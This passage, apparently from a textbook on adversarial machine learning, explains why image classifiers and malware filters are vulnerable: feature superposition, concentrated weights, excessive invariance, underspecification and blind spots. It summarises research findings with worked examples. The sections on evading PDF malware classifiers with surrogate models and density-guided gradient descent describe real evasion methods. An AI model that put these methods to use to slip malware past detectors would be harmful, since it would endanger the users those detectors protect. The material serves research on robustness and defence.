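An attacker can also exploit the way a network stores what it has learned. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and the next layer receives only that list. The length of the list is the layer's width, or its number of dimensions. Pictures and documents usually have many more useful features than a layer has dimensions, so an accurate network has to store several features in the same dimensions or drop information that it doesn't need to fit the training labels. Neither does much harm on ordinary inputs, but both can cause errors on inputs that an attacker designs.

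### Features that share directions

Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If feature i has direction vᵢ and is present in the input to degree aᵢ, the layer's activations are approximately

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

A later layer can read off feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ. If every direction has length 1, the result is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), with the sum running over every other feature i

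The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference from the other features, with each one's activation weighted by how much its direction overlaps with vⱼ. Perpendicular directions don't overlap, but a space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more than m features must therefore let some of them overlap, which is called superposition and is common in practice. For example, the image classifier ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 classes from only 512 numbers (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*).

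Superposition works because most features are absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes two features that share a single dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative. The sign shows which feature is present, as long as the two rarely occur together. The rarer the features are, the closer a simple nonlinear decoder gets to recovering both perfectly. However, this depends on how often features occur together in the data, and an attacker can combine them in ways that never appear there.

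For example, suppose a classifier has to decide which of four classes has the most evidence, but can store that evidence in only two dimensions. It could put classes 1 and 3 in opposite directions along one axis, and classes 2 and 4 in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. The score for class 1 is then its evidence minus the evidence for class 3, and the score for class 2 is its evidence minus the evidence for class 4.

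| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Scores | 0.45 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.5 |

The classifier classifies the original input correctly. The attacker then adds 0.15 to the evidence for class 3. Class 1 still has the most evidence, but its score falls to 0.45, and the classifier now outputs class 2.

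An attacker can make the changes smaller by spreading them out. Lowering the evidence for class 1 by 0.035 and raising the evidence for classes 2 and 3 by 0.035 each gives scores of 0.53 for class 1 and 0.535 for class 2. Class 2 wins, even though the evidence still favours class 1 by 0.565 to 0.535. With four dimensions, each class could have its own perpendicular direction, and neither attack would work. To make class 2 win, the attacker would have to give it more evidence than class 1, which would make class 2 the correct answer.

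### Attacks on a network with known features

Stevinson and colleagues tested this mechanism on a larger version of the same task. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, most of them zero, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. One matrix, Wₑ, compresses the input into m dimensions, and a second matrix computes the class scores from the result. Networks with fewer dimensions than classes still got over 95% of inputs right. The researchers can recalculate the true class after an attack, so they count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the true class. The data contain no misleading patterns, since every number is real evidence for its class.

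The overlaps determine the best attack. Let w₁ and w₂ be the directions along which the network reads classes 1 and 2. An alteration r changes the score of class 2 relative to class 1 by (w₂ − w₁) · Wₑr. For an alteration of a given length, this is largest when

r points in the direction Wₑᵀ(w₂ − w₁)

In the four-class example, that means lowering the evidence for classes 1 and 4 and raising it for classes 2 and 3 by equal amounts. The evidence for classes 3 and 4 changes only because their directions overlap with those of classes 1 and 2.

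Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the alterations that projected gradient descent found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. Random directions scored 0. The high scores are partly explained by the attack following the gradient, which in a linear network is made up of exactly these directions, so attacks that aren't given the gradient are a better test. With 90 classes, one that estimates the gradient from small trial changes scored 0.79, and one based on random search scored 0.55.

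The stronger evidence comes from removing the overlap. When the middle layer had one dimension per class, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget. Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class to stay perpendicular to the others in a network that still had overlaps elsewhere. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's evidence alone. In a further test, they kept the number of dimensions fixed, added classes and measured robust accuracy:

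| Width of the middle layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The losses at one class per dimension may be inputs that the network already got wrong, or attacks that changed the true class. Crowding matters, but so does width, since five dimensions were usually safer than two at the same level of crowding. The two effects are hard to separate completely because, for a fixed number of classes, giving each one its own direction requires adding dimensions, which also gives the network more capacity.

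### Why the same attack can work on different networks

Superposition could also explain why attacks transfer between models. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. When the pieces of evidence were independent, the networks arranged the classes in different ways, and an attack on one network worked on another only 5% of the time. When classes tended to occur in pairs, attacks transferred 33% of the time. When each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and attacks transferred 98% of the time.

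Their explanation is that training puts classes that often occur together in directions that interfere less. If the data have a lot of this structure, few good arrangements are left. The arrangements don't have to be identical, because the best attack depends only on the overlaps between directions, which don't change when the whole arrangement is rotated.

This result bears on the dispute over whether adversarial examples are bugs or features. With independent evidence, the attacks exploited the arbitrary way one network had arranged that evidence and rarely transferred to other networks, much like the adversarial examples that Nakkiran constructed. With strongly correlated evidence, the same mechanism produced attacks that nearly always transferred. So transfer doesn't prove that networks have learned the same fragile patterns from the data, because they may instead have learned sound patterns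 and packed them together in the same way.

### Overlap in image classifiers

To test whether the same holds for real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on four sets of photographs. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and varied its width. For each successful attack, they measured how far the alteration pushed the image towards each class and compared this with the shift predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original class and the attack's target class because including them would have inflated the agreement.

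For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions. In one example, a change that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

A network may have a bottleneck even if nobody builds one. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small during training, also reduces the number of dimensions a network uses. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay cut this number from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

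However, these correlations concern the form of an attack, and an attack can succeed in a different form. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between CIFAR-10 classes from 0.61 to 0.12 and raised clean accuracy from 57.6% to 89.1%. But robust accuracy against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, the share it still got right afterward fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues infer that low capacity isn't the only cause of the vulnerability, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images did improve with width. The result also suggests that overlap between the final class directions was not what limited robustness here. Features in earlier layers may still have overlapped, or the networks may have had other weaknesses that were just as easy to exploit. Stevinson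 and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, and accept that it isn't necessary.

### Does robustness reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis claim in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They tested whether superposition affects robustness and whether robustness affects superposition.

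Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct all 100. The networks don't sort inputs into classes, so the attacker tries to make the reconstruction as wrong as possible by changing the input by at most 10% of an average input's length. Networks store more features per dimension when each feature is rarer, so Gorton and Lewis varied rarity in the data to control this packing, called superposition. Across 30 networks, those that stored more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. Making features rarer also changes the inputs under attack, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make attacks harder, so it can't explain the result.

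To test the opposite direction, they trained networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones trained on equally rare features. In one pair they examined closely, features overlapped about half as much on average in the network trained on the mixture.

For reasons that remain unclear, vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, as in the four-class example, then rose again as they packed in more features. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements are safer than others with the same number of features. One possible reason for the drop is that these networks replace negative outputs with zero, so a feature can weaken its opposite but can't make it seem present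 when it is absent. In a classifier, though, weakening the right class may be enough for an attack, as the four-class example illustrates.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) repeated the toy experiment and found that adversarially trained networks drop more features, and that the features they keep tend to form opposite pairs. Elimadi then made 30 features strong and 70 weak. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at all four levels of rarity, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels. Any link this suggests between superposition and the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues is built into the data, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and an attack could easily swamp the weak ones. Elimadi doesn't explain why adversarial training favours opposite pairs, so the dip remains unexplained.

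The evidence from a real network is more indirect, because nobody can count the true features of ResNet-18. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. They reasoned that rebuilding the activations should be harder when the layer contains more superposition. The autoencoders made smaller errors on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 than on the ordinary one, which suggests that the robust versions had less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images altered with projected gradient descent activated 2.8 times as many dictionary entries as clean images did, while images altered with a one-step attack activated only 2% more.

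This experiment tested only whether robustness affects superposition. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in ResNet-18, so they couldn't test whether reducing it would make the network more robust. Adversarial training might also make activations easier to reconstruct for some other reason, although they couldn't think of one.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a more complicated pattern with a different measure. They also trained sparse autoencoders, but calculated each dictionary entry's share pᵢ of the total activation and from this the effective number of features,

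F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F is 4 if four entries are equally active, and close to 1 if one entry accounts for nearly all the activity. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase the amount of superposition while making the network more robust. This suggests that superposition doesn't cause vulnerability in any simple way, because adversarial training should then always reduce it. The increase happened when the task was easy and the network had capacity to spare. On harder tasks or in smaller networks, adversarial training reduced the number of features, as Gorton and Lewis had found.

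The two results may be compatible if the arrangement of features matters more than their number. A robust network with spare capacity could represent the same information several times. But both results depend on autoencoders finding the features that a network really uses, and they may not. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests of the features they find.

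Superposition lets a small network represent as many features as a much larger one. If it turns out to be a major cause of blind spots, removing it would mean representing fewer features or using a wider network, which needs more compute.

### Layers that amplify a few directions

Engineers often compress a network to run it on cheaper hardware. They may remove neurons that contribute little, or replace a large matrix of weights with a simpler one. This works best if most of a layer's weight is already concentrated in a small part of it. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) showed that such concentration can make a network easier to attack.

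A layer's weight matrix W stretches inputs by different amounts in different directions. Its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, are the stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest, σ₁, is the layer's worst-case gain, meaning the most by which it can lengthen any change to its input. A standard measure of the matrix's overall size is the Frobenius norm,

‖W‖_F = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

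Suppose a layer has 100 singular values, all equal to 1. Its Frobenius norm is 10 and its worst-case gain is 1. If instead four singular values are 5 and the rest are 0, the Frobenius norm is still 10 but the worst-case gain is 5. Testing with random noise would not reveal the difference, because the root-mean-square gain in a random direction is 1 in both cases. But an attacker who finds one of the four strong directions gets five times the effect from a perturbation of the same size.

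Barsbey and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let W have h singular values, let the k largest make up a share q of their total, and let the smallest of those k equal (1 − β)σ₁. These k values then add up to at least k(1 − β)σ₁. The total of all h values is at most √h · ‖W‖_F, so

σ₁ ≤ q/(1 − β) · (√h/k) · ‖W‖_F

The limit rises as fewer singular values dominate (smaller k) or as they become more unequal (larger β). It can be far above the actual gain. In the example, it is 1 for the even layer, which is exact, but 25 for the concentrated one, whose actual gain is 5. A rising upper limit therefore doesn't prove that the gain rises, although Barsbey and colleagues also derive lower limits with similar implications. A related limit covers layers in which a few rows of the matrix, each holding one neuron's weights, dominate. These layers amplify attacks that may change every input value slightly.

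The experiments support the theory more directly. Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, pushing a few singular values to dominate while holding the Frobenius norm constant. As those values became more dominant, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks lined up with the dominant directions and changed the hidden layer more. Accuracy under attack also fell in larger image networks, including vision transformers, and when a few neurons dominated instead of a few singular values. Adversarial training made all the networks more robust, but the concentrated ones were still less robust than the others.

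Concentration also made networks more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which a single alteration fools a classifier on many inputs. Making all the weights larger increased vulnerability to ordinary adversarial examples but not to universal ones. The vulnerability caused by concentration can also carry over to a new task. Barsbey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100, froze them, and fitted only a new final layer for CIFAR-10. More concentrated networks produced more vulnerable CIFAR-10 classifiers.

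Some earlier studies found that sparse networks, in which many weights are zero, are more robust than dense ones. Barsbey and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues (2025), who found that moderate sparsity can help but too much brings the vulnerability back. Barsbey and colleagues' own results suggest that two opposing effects explain this. A common way to make networks sparse also shrinks the remaining weights, which lowers the gain, while concentrating the weight raises it. In their experiments, the second effect eventually outweighed the first. Moderate sparsity may therefore help mainly because the weights are smaller rather than because of compression, and a developer could get the same benefit by keeping the weights small.

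A developer who needs a small network still faces a trade-off. Before pruning, an ordinary network was more accurate and more robust than one that Barsbey and colleagues had trained to be compressible. After they removed many of the ordinary network's filters, it did considerably worse than the compressible one. They reduced the problem by making the dominant filters more equal in size during training, but they doubt that it can be eliminated.

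### Information that a classifier ignores

So far the attacker has exploited changes that affect a network too much, but a network can also respond too little. A classifier that sorts images into ten classes must ignore nearly everything about them, and it may ignore something that matters.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) looks for pairs of inputs that a person would put in different classes but for which a network gives the same output. The paper calls these invariance-based adversarial examples. They are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, in which the output changes although the true class stays the same.

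Finding out what a network has ignored is usually hard because each layer may discard some information. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, without losing information, then uses the first few as class scores and ignores the rest. It performed about as well as standard networks on ImageNet, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18.

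They then took the class scores from one image and the ignored numbers from another, and ran the network backwards to produce a new image that looked like the second but had exactly the first one's scores for all 1,000 classes. They could combine almost any content with almost any set of scores. An attack on ResNet-152, an ordinary network, achieved nearly the same result by adjusting an image until its scores matched another image's.

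An attacker could use this method to give a forbidden image the same scores as a harmless one. The filter's owner couldn't catch it by rejecting uncertain answers, because the network would be exactly as confident as it is about the harmless image. The result is still a misclassified image, as in any successful evasion. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same image can often be described in both ways, depending on which original it is compared with.

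More data would not necessarily help. In one test, a network had to distinguish points on a small sphere from points on a large one in 100 dimensions. It reached 100% accuracy, yet its output stayed the same along some paths from the small sphere to the large one. A second classifier, trained only on the numbers that the first had ignored, didn't have this weakness, so the first network had kept the information it needed but hadn't used it.

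### Why training leaves useful information unused

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label and for nothing else. They express this with mutual information, written I, which measures how many bits one variable saves in describing another. If z is the set of class scores and u is the set of unused numbers, the information that an image x carries about its label y is

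I(y; x) = I(y; z) + I(y; u | z)

The last term is the information that u adds once z is known. If the scores already predict the labels perfectly, this term is zero, even if u would predict them equally well on its own. Making the scores depend on anything in u then wouldn't improve the training objective. Similarly, in the two-part code for emails, once "winner" accounts for the labels, a second word that marks the same emails can't shorten the message.

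Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that gave away the digit. Networks trained on these images made no errors on them. When the pixel was removed, a standard network got 73.8% of images wrong, although the digits were unchanged. In another test, the background texture indicated the digit during training but was random afterwards, and the error rate was 87.8%.

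Their remedy adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the unused numbers, and trains the main network to make it fail. This pushes all the information about the class into the scores. For the network that can run backwards, the remedy lowered the error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test, but the network still relied heavily on clues that had disappeared.

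The results also limit what one can expect from an information bottleneck, a training method that penalises a network for keeping information about the input beyond what it needs to predict the label. Discarding irrelevant detail should help, since an attacker can't exploit a detail that has no effect on the output, but the training data alone determine what counts as relevant. With ten equally common digits, the label contains about 3.3 bits of information, and the added pixel and the shape of the digit each supply all of it. A network can keep just those 3.3 bits using either source, so the penalty doesn't favour the one an attacker can't change.

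Hand-written rules ignore information too. A filter that blocks emails containing "winner" ignores every other word. Anyone who reads the rule can see this, but Jacobsen and colleagues had to build a special kind of network to find out what a learned classifier ignores.

### When training for robustness makes a classifier too insensitive

The usual defences against small changes can make this second problem worse. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer for every input within a distance ε of a training example, which is right only if all those inputs belong to the same class. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones.

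*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why this can happen. Standard distances between images don't match human judgement. A small change in the right place can turn a 3 into a 5, while a larger change spread over the background leaves it a 3. If a network is robust to changes up to size ε, and ε is big enough to cover the harmless change, it also covers the one that alters the digit, so the network must get the 5 wrong. If ε is smaller, the harmless change may still make the network misread the 3.

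They tested this on MNIST, the only image set on which researchers had achieved robustness to large changes. An automated method altered 100 test images to look like other digits, and 40 people classified the results along with unaltered images. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 21 of the 100 images. With a limit of 0.4, they did so for 37. Altering images by hand succeeded 88% of the time at 0.4.

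Tramèr and colleagues then checked whether classifiers agreed with people about the images that had changed class. With a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained with the same limit never agreed. Training with larger limits made the problem worse, and even limits below 0.1 left networks more vulnerable to these images than undefended networks.

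One classifier had a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test images, its designers had proved that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make it give an answer other than the original label. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is valid, but it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and for many of these images the answer should have changed. Robust accuracy has the same limitation, because it also counts the original label as correct for every input within the budget.

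A classifier that ignores real differences between digits can still do well on ordinary MNIST test images, because some patterns in MNIST predict the digit even after large changes to the pixels. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, even when each pixel can change by 0.4. It would be a poor clue in handwriting generally, but the people who prepared MNIST centred and tidied the digits, which removed much of the natural variation. A classifier that avoids fragile patterns may therefore come to depend on robust ones that have little to do with the class. Tramèr and colleagues tried to prevent this by also rotating and shifting the images during training. The resulting classifiers agreed with people more often, but those trained to withstand large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended one.

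How much this matters for photographs depends on how much an attacker may change the image. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 per pixel, which rarely changes what a person sees. Some defences have aimed to withstand changes of up to 32/255, and Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of this size can turn an image of one class into another. Small objects are a problem at any resolution, because an attacker can replace one without changing many pixels. In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by the same ℓ₂ distance as random noise that is barely visible.

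A distance measure would solve the problem if it placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the original classification task, because anyone who had one could classify a new image perfectly by looking up the nearest labelled example.

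## Inputs unlike anything in the training data

An attacker can imitate a pattern that a classifier has learned, or submit inputs about which it has learned nothing. Two rules that agree on every training example have the same average training loss, even if they give different outputs on such inputs. The classifier will still give an answer for these inputs unless its designer adds an option to refuse.

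A classifier can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Many classifiers turn a score s into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If s is a weighted sum of the features, it grows in proportion to the input's distance from the decision boundary. An input with a score of 1 gets a probability of 73%, and one ten times as far from the boundary gets 99.995%, even if no training example is near it.

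### Two boundaries around the same data

Suppose a malware filter describes each file by two numbers between 0 and 100, so that every file is a point in a square. In the training data, all the malicious files lie within 5 units of the point (20, 20), and all the legitimate ones within 5 units of (70, 70). One possible rule blocks every file within 10 units of (20, 20) and allows the rest. Another allows every file within 10 units of (70, 70) and blocks the rest. Both rules classify every training example correctly, and a test set from the same source would not reveal a difference between them.

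The rule that draws a circle around the malicious files labels 97% of the square legitimate, although the legitimate files occupy less than 1% of it. A malicious file at (20, 20) can escape detection by moving just over 10 units in any direction. If the circle encloses the legitimate files instead, only 3% of the square is labeled legitimate. The same malicious file then has to move about 61 units in one particular direction, and it ends up close to real legitimate files.

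Drawing the boundary tightly around the legitimate class is called enclosure. Its disadvantage is that it blocks new kinds of legitimate file. A harmless file at (70, 90) would get through the filter that encloses the malicious class but not the one that encloses the legitimate class. The loss is the same for both rules, so something else determines which one training produces.

### How the training procedure fills the gaps

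In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many rules that are equally accurate on test data but behave differently in other conditions.

The paper illustrates this with a model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per day therefore fit the early case counts exactly as well as rates of 0.5 and 0.3, because both differences are 0.2. But in the standard model, the first pair leads to a peak with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of 9%. Counting more early cases wouldn't show which pair is right.

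D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers. They trained many copies of one network and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on altered images, such as pixelated ones. Networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina also differed in accuracy on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

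Chance is only part of what fills the gaps. The design of the classifier also matters, and it affects every copy in the same way. A support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, for example, computes the score

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

where the xᵢ are training examples, the yᵢ are their classes (+1 or −1), and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. Far from every example, all the exponentials are close to zero and g(x) is approximately b. The sign of this one number therefore decides the class of nearly all the empty space.

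### Gradient descent with a density term

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, worked out how an attacker should deal with these regions. In their setting, a classifier computes a score g(x), which is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and tries to

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

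where d measures how much the attacker has changed the input. The aim is the lowest possible score, because a defender could catch an input that barely crosses the boundary by moving the threshold slightly.

The attack uses projected gradient descent to lower g and stops when a step no longer improves the score meaningfully. An attacker who doesn't know g can run the attack on a surrogate, a substitute classifier trained on similar data. If the attacker can see the target's outputs, they can use them to label that data.

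The descent can stop too early where the classifier's output is nearly flat. In a neural network whose output g is a probability between 0 and 1, the gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). If the network is 99.9% sure that a file is malicious, this factor is about 0.001, and a step in any direction barely changes the output. The output of the RBF support vector machine is also nearly flat far from its training examples, because all its exponentials are close to zero there.

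Biggio and colleagues trace the problem to g, which estimates how likely each class is for a given x but not p(x), how common inputs like x are. Descent can therefore lead into a region where p(x) is close to zero and get stuck there. Whether the input gets past the classifier then depends on which class training happened to assign to that region. An attacker using a surrogate can't be sure of the result, because the target may assign the region a different class.

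Their solution adds a second term to the objective:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) · Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), with the sum running over n legitimate samples

k is large when x is close to the sample xᵢ and falls towards zero with distance, at a rate set by h. The sum therefore estimates the density of legitimate samples around x, and λ sets the weight of this estimate in F. Even where g is flat, F can slope towards real legitimate files. In the two-dimensional example, plain descent is enough to move a file out of a circle around the malicious files. If the circle instead surrounds the legitimate files, plain descent might get stuck in an empty corner of the square, while the added term moves the file towards the circle.

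This route is usually longer, so the attacker has to change more. Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. With λ = 0, the attack quickly produced an image that the classifier labeled a 7 but that barely resembled one. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

### Adding keywords to malicious PDFs

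The main experiment used PDF files, which can carry malicious code. The classifiers counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Each keyword describes a type of embedded object. Removing an object may corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues let the attacker only increase the counts. The distance d was the number of keywords added, up to 50.

They used 500 malicious files from a public collection and 500 harmless ones from the web, and repeatedly split them into halves for training and testing. They set each classifier's threshold so that it blocked 0.5% of harmless files, then measured how many malicious files got through.

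An attacker with full knowledge of a linear support vector machine could almost always evade it by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until it reached the maximum count of 100, then moved on to the next. An RBF support vector machine was harder to evade. Neural networks seemed much more robust than either, mostly because the attack's gradient descent stopped after a few steps in flat regions.

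Adding the density term, with λ = 500, made the attack evade the neural networks and the RBF machine much more often. It made the attack less effective against the linear machine, because descent already worked without the term and adding it only lengthened the path. Attackers who knew neither the trained classifier nor its training data did almost as well as those who knew everything. They needed only 100 files to train a surrogate, a fifth of the number used to train the target.

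An earlier test shows how misleading a failed attack can be. Biggio and Roli recount that the designers of another PDF malware detector attacked their own RBF support vector machine and got only 0.025% of malicious files past it. The designers thought its nonlinear form made it robust, but they had used an attack suited to linear classifiers. When they later tried gradient descent, nonlinear detectors turned out to be vulnerable too.

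### When enclosure fails

Biggio and colleagues suggested training classifiers to enclose the legitimate class, for example by penalising them for labelling regions with little training data as legitimate. An attacker would then have to imitate legitimate files closely, which may be impossible if the malicious file must still contain a working exploit. They expected such a classifier to block more legitimate files by mistake.

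Their PDF experiment also shows how enclosure can fail. The classifier uses only keyword counts, and the attacker can add keywords without touching the exploit. If a malicious file's counts match those of a legitimate file, the two files are the same point in feature space, and no boundary can separate them. This isn't always possible, because a malicious file may already have more of some keyword than any legitimate file. Enclosure helps in that case, but the protection comes from the choice of features.

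Biggio and Roli use "blind-spot" for evasion inputs in regions that contain little training data. A suitable learning method can counter those inputs, but not ones whose features are indistinguishable from those of another class. The only remedy for the second kind is to change the features, either by choosing ones that an attacker can't easily manipulate or by retraining the layers that compute them.

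One example is the vision system of a humanoid robot, which recognises 28 kinds of object. A deep network turns each image into a list of features, and support vector machines classify the list. A version designed to resist altered images also rejected any image whose features were far from those of the training examples. This worked only against small alterations, and it reduced accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. With larger alterations, an image of a laundry detergent could be given features indistinguishable from those of a cup, although the picture still looked nothing like a cup.

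The altered picture was therefore an unusual image, even though its list of features was ordinary. A detector of unusual inputs has the same problem, because its output depends only on the representation it receives.

### Robustness away from the training images

An adversarially trained classifier still depends on where its training examples lie, because the training provides no direct evidence about images far from them. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested whether robustness declines with distance from the training data.

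One study found that attacks on adversarially trained networks tended to succeed more often on test images further from the training set. This was true on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The study attacked only images that the networks classified correctly. It measured distance in the activations of a late layer of a network instead of in pixels, and averaged each test image's distance to the five nearest training images.

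This correlation doesn't establish the cause, since unusual images may also be harder to classify and so lie closer to a decision boundary. Comparing the datasets adds only a little evidence. Attacks succeeded on 6.4% of images for Fashion-MNIST, 9.7% for MNIST and 37.9% for CIFAR-10, and the estimated difference between training and test data increased in the same order. But Zhang and colleagues used a different perturbation budget for each dataset, and they compared only three.

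Their second experiment is more informative because it changed the images directly. They altered every pixel of a test image by the same rule,

x′ = αx + β

on a scale from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white. A value of α slightly below 1 reduces the contrast, and a small positive β makes the image lighter. People can easily read the resulting digits, and the adversarially trained MNIST network still classified at least 98.1% of them correctly. Zhang and colleagues then attacked these new images. They call this a blind-spot attack, because it starts from an ordinary-looking image that the training data don't cover well.

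With α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, white strokes stay white and the black background becomes 10% grey. The share of successful attacks rose from 9.7% to 93.65%. Lower contrast might itself make attacks easier, but 82.5% still succeeded when the budget was reduced in proportion to α.

The results follow a simple pattern when we sort them by how bright the attacker can make the background. The table gives brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

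| α and β | Background before attack | Perturbation budget | Brightest background after attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 0.9 and 0 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
| 0.9 and 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.20% |
| 0.7 and 0 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.9 and 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.50% |
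| 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 0.7 and 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

One likely explanation is that the network had learned to ignore brightness below about 0.3. The background of an MNIST image is pure black, and the attacks used in training could raise its brightness to at most 0.3. Ignoring everything below that level therefore works on every training image, attacked or not. Nothing in the training data shows that the rule would fail on a slightly grey background.

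Zhang and colleagues say the result occurs because the change moves images away from the training data. But by their own measure, the altered images were barely further away than the originals, too little for a defender to detect them reliably. The grey background affected this network's robustness, but the distance measure captured almost none of that effect.

The effect was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where attacks succeeded on 62.6% of images with α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, while accuracy before the attack stayed at about 86%. Defences that train a network to be provably robust gave very similar results, since their training also covers only a limited set of images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that changing the background exceeds the perturbation budget these defences were designed for, but a real attacker has no reason to respect that budget. They argue that such gaps in training coverage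 are almost inevitable in high-dimensional data.

### A losing strategy that beats a superhuman Go program

The board game Go is a good test of whether more capable systems have fewer gaps, especially systems trained against an opponent. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

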